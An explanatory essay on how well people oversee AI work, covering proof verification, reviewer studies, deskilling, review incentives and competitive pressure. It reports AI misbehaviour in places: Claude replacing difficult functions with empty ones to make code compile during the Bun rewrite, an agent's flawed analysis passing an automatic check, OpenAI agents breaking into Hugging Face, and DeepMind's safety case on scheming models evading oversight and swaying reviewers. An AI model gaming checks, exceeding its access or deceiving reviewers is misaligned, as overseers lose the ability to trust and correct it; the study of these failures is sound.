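The gap between certainty and understanding is widest for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released 17.4 million lines of Lean without a written paper. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, told NPR that nobody understood the proof, himself included, but that he was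 more confident in it than in any other he had seen.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A result about fluids, with a proof written for people, came first and the Riemann hypothesis came last. A proof's length alone doesn't determine how well people understand the result. Udinmwen (2026) describes in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* how Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, but mathematicians can still read the original 129 pages.

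A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by another mathematician without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), about eight hours later readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. More capable AI therefore helped to check an ordinary human argument as well as a formal one.

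Even a formal proof leaves a reader with work to do. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions for AI-written Lean code:

- Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can be used to answer most of the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first was fairly easy to answer because Lean's shared library already contained a definition that people had reviewed before the proof existed.

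Oversight is harder when an AI system supplies both the statement and the proof. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October. In a passage posted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard noted that about 38 of these files didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that it covered the whole paper.

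A written explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found this mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written one is wrong, but a mathematician who learns the method from the written version is relying on an argument the computer never checked.

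For many uses of a theorem or a program, it is enough to know that it is correct. A phone company can install a verified library without understanding the proof. People need to understand why a result is correct when they want to apply an idea to a new case or decide whether the theorem answers the question they had in mind.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach from software to the behaviour of AI systems. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

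In a hypothetical insulin pump controlled by AI, the safety specification is that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below 4 units. The world model assumes that each dose of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3 units. If the patient is at 10, a verifier can approve two doses, because even the strongest response leaves 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. It would reject three. The AI that chooses the doses could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the pump gives only doses that pass the check.

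If the proposal worked for AI in general, people could have an opaque, capable system and strong evidence that it is safe. The obvious objection is that the physical and social world is hard to describe formally. Suppose the patient has been exercising and each dose now lowers blood sugar by 4 units. Two doses would take it down to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about how the patient responds would be wrong.

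A little probability shows how much depends on the world model. Let ε be the proved limit on the chance of harm when the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit is just over 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. People need experiments and medical knowledge to reduce δ, and no proof checker can determine when they have enough.

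Social effects are harder still to specify, since nobody has a formula for whether advice manipulates a voter or treats a tenant fairly. Even artificial systems can lack a precise description. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no exact written definition. In practice, its main implementation defines the language, so their AI agents had to build a formal version by copying that program's code. The work produced 418 bug reports. If programmers haven't fully specified a language they designed, a complete specification of acceptable behaviour in society is far off.

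Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where people will use the system. A model for the insulin pump can leave out the economy. It can also cover a wider range of responses than patients actually have, so the guarantee holds without an exact prediction. When people are unsure which world model is right, the proposal allows several, or a probability distribution over them.

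This reply is convincing for narrow systems but much weaker for a general assistant. A general assistant is useful because it handles many kinds of tasks, and the model has to cover the parts of the world that all of them involve. A company could prove that its software stops an email agent from writing to any address outside an approved list, but the agent could still send a ruinous message to an approved address. So a version of the frontier claim still holds: a guarantee that covers everything people care about becomes harder to get as a system's range of tasks grows.

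Engineers' work since 2024 has mostly stayed within software. AlphaProof Code has all three components on a small scale, with security properties as the specification, a mathematical model of a processor as the world model, and Lean as the verifier. The 123-library project also allowed for uncertainty about its surroundings, since its proofs hold for every operating system response that the model permits. Patients and voters, however, don't follow exact rules as processors are designed to.

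Another recent project, Anthropic's FlashProve, uses proofs to let customers verify which AI model answered their prompt, though this takes 70 to 95 times the usual computation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The check could expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but a false or harmful answer from the right model would still pass.

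## How well people review AI work

Few kinds of AI work come with a machine-checked proof, so someone usually has to read the result and decide whether to accept it. Even reviewers with enough time and a clear duty to check miss many errors. Psychologists explained some of the reasons decades before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often want to remove the operator because they think people are unreliable. But the operator still has to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

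People are bad at watching for rare events. Research on vigilance has found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

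Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when something goes wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

Bainbridge also thought that part of the operator's job, checking the computer's decisions, was impossible. A plant installs a computer because it makes some decisions better than people do, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are good. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in time and can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene,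 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Unlike plant operators, reviewers of AI work can usually read a program or a contract at their own pace, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply to them directly. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgement, points out that generative AI brings back the same ironies by moving skilled workers from producing content to evaluating it.

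### Errors that reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Some reviewers overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and others follow a wrong recommendation that they would have rejected from a colleague. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found the bias in both experts and novices and found that training and instructions had not prevented it.

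AI suggestions can have a very large effect on reviewers' accuracy. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skills as a fallback, cites a 2023 radiology experiment in which inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well programmers review a coding agent's code. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two its code failed an automatic check. In the other two, the code contained a silent defect, an error that the check didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

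| Group or situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| All participants | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 50% (12 of 24) |
| One correct task in between | 9% (1 of 11) |

Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure will therefore tell a manager very little. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

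People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching defects than people who rarely did. Knowing Python did help, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. The last row of the table covers only 11 tasks by six people, so it is at most suggestive. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Practice might also have helped them improve, but their confidence remained just as poor a guide.

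Reviewers are probably less alert in ordinary work than they were in this experiment, where the agent got two-thirds of the tasks wrong. People who use a good agent may see dozens of correct results in a row. In earlier interviews by the same team, one user said they checked the AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Paying people to stay alert

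Employers might try paying people to review AI work carefully. In 2026 the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, described an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that this gets harder as AI improves. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Reviewing takes effort, and when errors are rare, nearly all of that effort goes into confirming work that was already correct.

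A simple illustration shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, that the AI makes errors at rate *e*, and that a check catches an error with probability *q*. The employer can't see whether the reviewer has checked, and pays a reward *R* only when the reviewer catches an error. A check then earns *eqR* on average, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if:

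*R* ≥ *c* / (*eq*)

If *c* is $1 and *q* is 0.8, the minimum reward is $25 when the AI makes errors 5% of the time and $1,250 when it makes them 0.1% of the time.

The larger reward doesn't raise the employer's average cost of $1 per item, because reviewers earn it less often. But at a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer would check about 1,250 items for each reward, and a payment that large would give reviewers a reason to report errors that weren't there.

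The cost does explode if the employer instead pays for every correct item. A reviewer who never looks will still collect the payment whenever the AI is right. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by only *eq*, so the minimum payment is the same *c*/(*eq*), but now the employer pays it for almost every item:

| AI error rate | Minimum reward | Average pay per item, rewarding catches | Average pay per item, rewarding correct results |
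|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $1 | $24.75 |
| 1% | $125 | $1 | $124.75 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1 | $1,249.75 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers care only about average earnings, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. For more elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, such as bonuses for a whole batch or for agreeing with other reviewers, the lower bound they proved grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*e*, but still without limit.

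Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer inserts a known error in 5% of items and pays $25 for each one the reviewer corrects, a check that costs the reviewer $1 is worthwhile however rarely the AI itself fails. Bainbridge warned against a similar practice because operators who see a system fail more often will stop trusting it. This objection is weaker for paperwork than for a control room, since an employer can tell reviewers about the scheme and remove the planted errors afterwards. The planted errors must still be indistinguishable from real ones, or reviewers will look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, though this requires a large enough supply of them.

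The formula also shows when to check less. Other benefits aside, checking every item pays only if each error would cost at least *c*/(*eq*). With an error rate of 0.1%, a firm would waste money checking everything for mistakes that cost $100 each, but a hospital looking for missed cancers would not. Reviewers who know where the AI tends to fail can also concentrate on the riskiest items. If all the errors fall within a recognisable 2% of items, the error rate there is 5%, and the minimum reward drops from $1,250 back to $25. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

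In these models, people weigh effort against pay, and professional pride and fear of hurting someone are left out. Those motives probably make many reviewers work harder than the formula predicts. But participants in the programming experiment missed defects while believing they had checked well enough, and a bigger reward won't necessarily correct that belief.

### When a person improves the result

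*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The experiments predate current models, so they are now mainly useful for showing which conditions favoured collaboration.

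Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, such as classifying an image. They tended to do better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing. Adding AI usually improved people's results when they were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone.

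*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how agents might change markets and firms, reports that in a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky got better results by delegating the whole task to AI than by combining AI with people.

People can still add a lot when the work is organised around what they know. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study of demand planning by Brau and colleagues, in which well-designed collaboration substantially outperformed both machine learning alone and the usual practice of letting people adjust a forecast. In colonoscopy, software can't replace the doctor, who has to guide the camera and remove what the software finds. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised by 8.1 percentage points the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can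 become cancer.

Qi and Wang offer one explanation for why a better AI can make the combined result of human and AI work worse. In their mathematical model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. Total performance rises as the AI improves if the worker judges the AI accurately, but a worker who overestimates it can reduce their effort faster than the AI's errors decline. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and a reviewer corrects half of the other 20, for a total of 90. A better AI gets 85 right, but the reviewer thinks it is almost perfect and corrects only 3 of its 15 errors, for a total of 88.

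There is some evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer, and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the developers misjudged their own work, which they knew well.

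An older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the effect of AI quality more directly. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Average accuracy can hide whether a reviewer prevents the most serious errors, which is what matters most to an overseer. A reviewer who makes ten routine answers wrong but catches one fatal dose would look useless in most of these experiments. To justify keeping that reviewer, a hospital would still need evidence that people catch fatal doses, and the experiments on silent defects and wrong suggestions give little reason to assume they do.

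### Loss of skill in colonoscopy and aviation

Bainbridge's warning about skill concerns what people can do when the machine is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

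The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but AI may not have caused all of it. The doctors saw different patients in the two periods. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

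Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After the centres introduced the AI, they switched it on for some days and off for others. A doctor who had grown used to its prompts might search less carefully on a day without them, and could perhaps return to their earlier performance by paying more attention.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The study measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

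| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. The AI therefore doesn't seem to have taught the beginners anything lasting or damaged anyone's skill.

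The Norwegian study is larger and follows doctors for longer, which makes rapid deskilling look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. It can't rule out a small loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also used different measures. Even if the Polish estimate is right, patients might benefit overall, since a 6-point loss when doctors work without AI matters less if the AI is almost always on and adds about 8 points.

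Aviation has a longer history of automation. A 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, cited by Gan and Gan, found that recent practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a bad sign for people who review AI work, because reviewing is almost entirely thinking.

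Gan and Gan modelled why an organisation might deliberately let such skills decline. When an automatic checker works well, an extra hour of human practice prevents few additional errors, so practice looks like a poor use of money. In their numerical example, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a strong checker detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not workplace data. Stopping practice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the better checker lowers the organisation's expected costs overall, but it would be one if the organisation had also promised a regulator that its staff could take over at any moment.

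*The Institutional Window* adds a reason why skills might be harder to maintain as AI improves. Its model assumes that people learn when they work on a case where the AI fails, and forget when they leave cases to the machine. If *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting, the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant is:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

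For example, if people learn from failures ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on 67% of cases when the AI fails 5% of the time, and on 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. This result depends on the assumption that people learn less from checking a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure. If they learned equally well from both, the AI's reliability would not affect the share of cases they must work on.

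### Skills that never develop

Experienced doctors and pilots acquired their skills before the automation arrived. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, considers university students who have AI from the start. Osano argues that these students may need to do routine mathematics themselves before they can judge it, contrary to the popular hope that AI will do the routine work while students learn to judge and verify it.

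Osano's argument depends on whether a check is bounded or unbounded. Bounded checks, such as putting a claimed solution back into an equation or checking a finished Sudoku, take much less skill than finding the answer. Unbounded checks include deciding whether a population will keep growing exponentially or level off, or whether a step in a proof is valid and not just plausible. For these, a student needs about as much competence as it takes to do the work, and sometimes more. AI is most tempting to use on problems that need unbounded checks, where students who have always relied on it are least able to spot its errors. Osano calls this verification instability.

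Calculators seem to be evidence against Osano's view, since they didn't cause the general collapse in mathematical competence that people feared. Osano replies that calculators do only arithmetic, so students still had to learn how to set up a problem and construct a proof. Calculators also don't produce fluent explanations of wrong answers. Generative AI can attempt every part of the task, so students don't have to learn any of it by doing it themselves.

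Experiments support part of this argument. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students different forms of help with mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse in the exam, so the harm depended on how the AI was used.

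An experiment quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that using AI impaired programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. Participants in the silent-defect experiment needed those reading and debugging skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about experts who work slightly outside their field, such as an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

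All this evidence covers short periods, and none of it follows students into jobs where they review AI. Osano himself leaves open whether people must do mathematics by hand before they can check it, or whether that is only how universities have always taught it. If AI can teach the same understanding in another way, students could delegate more of the work without becoming worse reviewers.

### DeepMind's comparison with employees

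AI companies also rely on human review when they argue that their models are safe. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm inside the company. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so the same oversight should also stop a less skilled AI.

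*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) objected that DeepMind had "asserted, not demonstrated" this. DeepMind's diagram of the argument listed threat modelling and examples as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also questioned whether oversight of employees works as well as the argument requires. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single bad change that nobody had to hide.

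These cases show that severe harm doesn't require stealth, though they don't show how often ordinary oversight fails. The reviewers also object that AI differs from employees in ways that make it harder to review. A model can work much faster than people and produce more than they can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. A model with superhuman coding skill might also get a harmful change approved because nobody understands it.

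DeepMind had listed several of these differences, but the reviewers thought it had left them unresolved. They also pointed to DeepMind's tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. If a model can influence its reviewers that often, it may need much less stealth than the safety case assumed.

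## Why speed and competition reduce review

Even a reviewer who catches every error needs time, and review takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work speeds up. A firm may therefore drop a review that works, and competition makes this more tempting.

### When review doesn't get faster

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share. Engineers call the resulting limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any job in which one part doesn't speed up. If human review took a share *f* of the original time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then:

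overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including 10 hours of review:

| Speed-up of the other work | Total time | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours | 9.9 | 99% |

The review takes 10 hours however fast the AI becomes, so the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Before AI, dropping the review would have saved a tenth of the time. Once the other work is 100 times faster, dropping it cuts the project from 10.9 hours to 0.9, so the firm can finish 12 projects in the time one would take with review. The review still catches the same errors, but it now delays far more work.

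The law assumes that review time stays fixed. Better tools can shorten it, as can dividing the work among several reviewers. It can also grow if AI produces more material than people would have written.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is Anthropic's widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices.

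At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, one minute of that output takes more than four hours to read. The original program had 535,496 lines, so reading a translation of the same length once would take about 1,780 hours, or 45 working weeks. The change Sumner merged added just over a million lines, which would take nearly 3,400 hours to read. With a single reader, the 11-day project would again have taken a year or two.

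Waiting also creates more work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because engineers keep adding features to the old version and then have to add them to the new one.

Sumner relied mainly on automated tests. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. They made more than a million individual checks on each operating system for which he gives figures, and he confirmed that none had been skipped. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, without its author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

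Sumner also read many of the agents' outputs and compared much of the new code with the old. When he found a recurring fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, he told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long explanations.

The new version passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. A comment beside the value labelled it a "stand-in", so a person reading that line might well have caught the mistake. Another fault appeared only in release versions, because Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust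 removes from them.

Skipping a complete reading was probably the right decision here. The new version fixed 128 bugs, and when Anthropic began using it in its own coding agent, Claude Code, in June, Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". But automated checking suits translations well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Tests can't establish what a new product should do, or show that its engineers understand it well enough to maintain it. Sumner made the translated code easier to understand by keeping it close to the original, so that people who knew the old code could follow the new.

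### How people supervise agents

Bun was an unusually large project, but AI-written code was already normal at Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each action as they gain experience, and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

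The interruptions are only partial evidence of careful monitoring. In about a third, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also found that, among other companies' agents running on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people take part least in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

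Users seem to give agents more freedom partly because they trust them more and take on more ambitious projects, not just because the models improve. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and they lengthened steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that users drop checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. When requests were on, users approved 97% of them. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless, so Anthropic had an outside firm test 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these participants, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and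 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. For commands of this kind, replacing the person with the classifier improved safety as well as speed. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most users in August 2026.

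Anthropic gains commercially from this conclusion, since it reports that teams using the classifier submit about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and might have been more careful with their own files. The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users were much more critical of plans than of single commands, and rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. This may only be because plans contained more to disagree with. But a plan takes a few minutes to read and comes before the work, whereas a request to run one command interrupts it. An organisation with little time for human review will probably get more from reviewing plans than from reviewing single commands.

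An agent can still depart from an approved plan. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, call this the goal-plan-execution gap. Errors can enter when the agent turns a goal into a plan, and again when it carries out the plan. In a biology laboratory they studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the error only by going through the agent's steps.

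Reviewing the steps can take longer than the task justifies. In another example Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. To produce a two-word answer, they exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Some checks take only seconds. The lead researcher at the laboratory could tell whether the agent had analysed the wrong data from a graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. The graph wouldn't reveal every mistake, and would still look plausible if the agent shifted all its labels by one frame of video. But under a deadline, people are much more likely to do a check that takes seconds than one that takes half an hour. Passi and Singh argue that developers neglect such aids because the market rewards "seamless completion over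 inspectable work", and because adding an approval button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent did. Their fieldwork supports the claim about difficulty better than the claim about the market, which they didn't study directly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the person approving an agent's actions is usually the person who wants the task finished. It proposes assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and removing productivity targets that penalize careful checking. It also warns of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, and later models will produce more of them. The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements of its own. The 97% approval rate makes its premise plausible, but nobody has shown that the loop is happening.

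### The safety tax and two competing firms

The safety tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. OpenAI lost some accuracy, for example, when it trained a model to write checkable solutions. A developer may choose to cover the cost of a safety feature itself so that customers have one less reason to switch it off. Anthropic, for instance, stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computation that its classifier uses.

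A firm that pays the tax may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn $10 million when they work at the same speed, before paying for review. Careful review costs a firm $2 million. If only one firm cuts it, that firm's products come out sooner and take $4 million of business from the other. Each firm that cuts review also causes accidents that cost *both* firms $3 million, because the public loses trust in AI products generally. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

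| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 11 |
| A cuts review | A earns 11, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps its review, A earns 11 by cutting and 8 by keeping. If B cuts, A earns 4 by cutting and 1 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both cut and earn 4, although each would earn 8 if both kept their reviews. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both managers may know that review prevents accidents and still decide to cut it.

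The usual reply is that customers, insurers and accident costs can give firms a financial reason to keep review. Suppose a firm that cuts review also loses $4 million through cancelled contracts, higher insurance premiums and repairs. If the other firm keeps review, cutting earns $7 million and keeping earns $8 million. If the other firm cuts, cutting earns nothing and keeping earns $1 million. Both firms therefore do better by keeping review. With these numbers, any private loss above $3 million is enough, because without it a firm that cuts review saves $2 million, wins $4 million and loses $3 million to accidents, a net gain of $3 million.

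This works only if customers and insurers can tell which firm reviews its work properly, and if accidents happen soon enough to affect the decision. A law requiring both firms to review would also change the table.

Accidents seem to have affected developers' decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

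Customers are a less consistent influence, and some push the other way. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement gave the military wide latitude. The dispute shows that a large customer may punish a supplier for setting limits and quickly find another, although it concerned the uses of AI rather than the review of its work.

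### What developers have chosen

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy that no longer commits the company to pause on its own.

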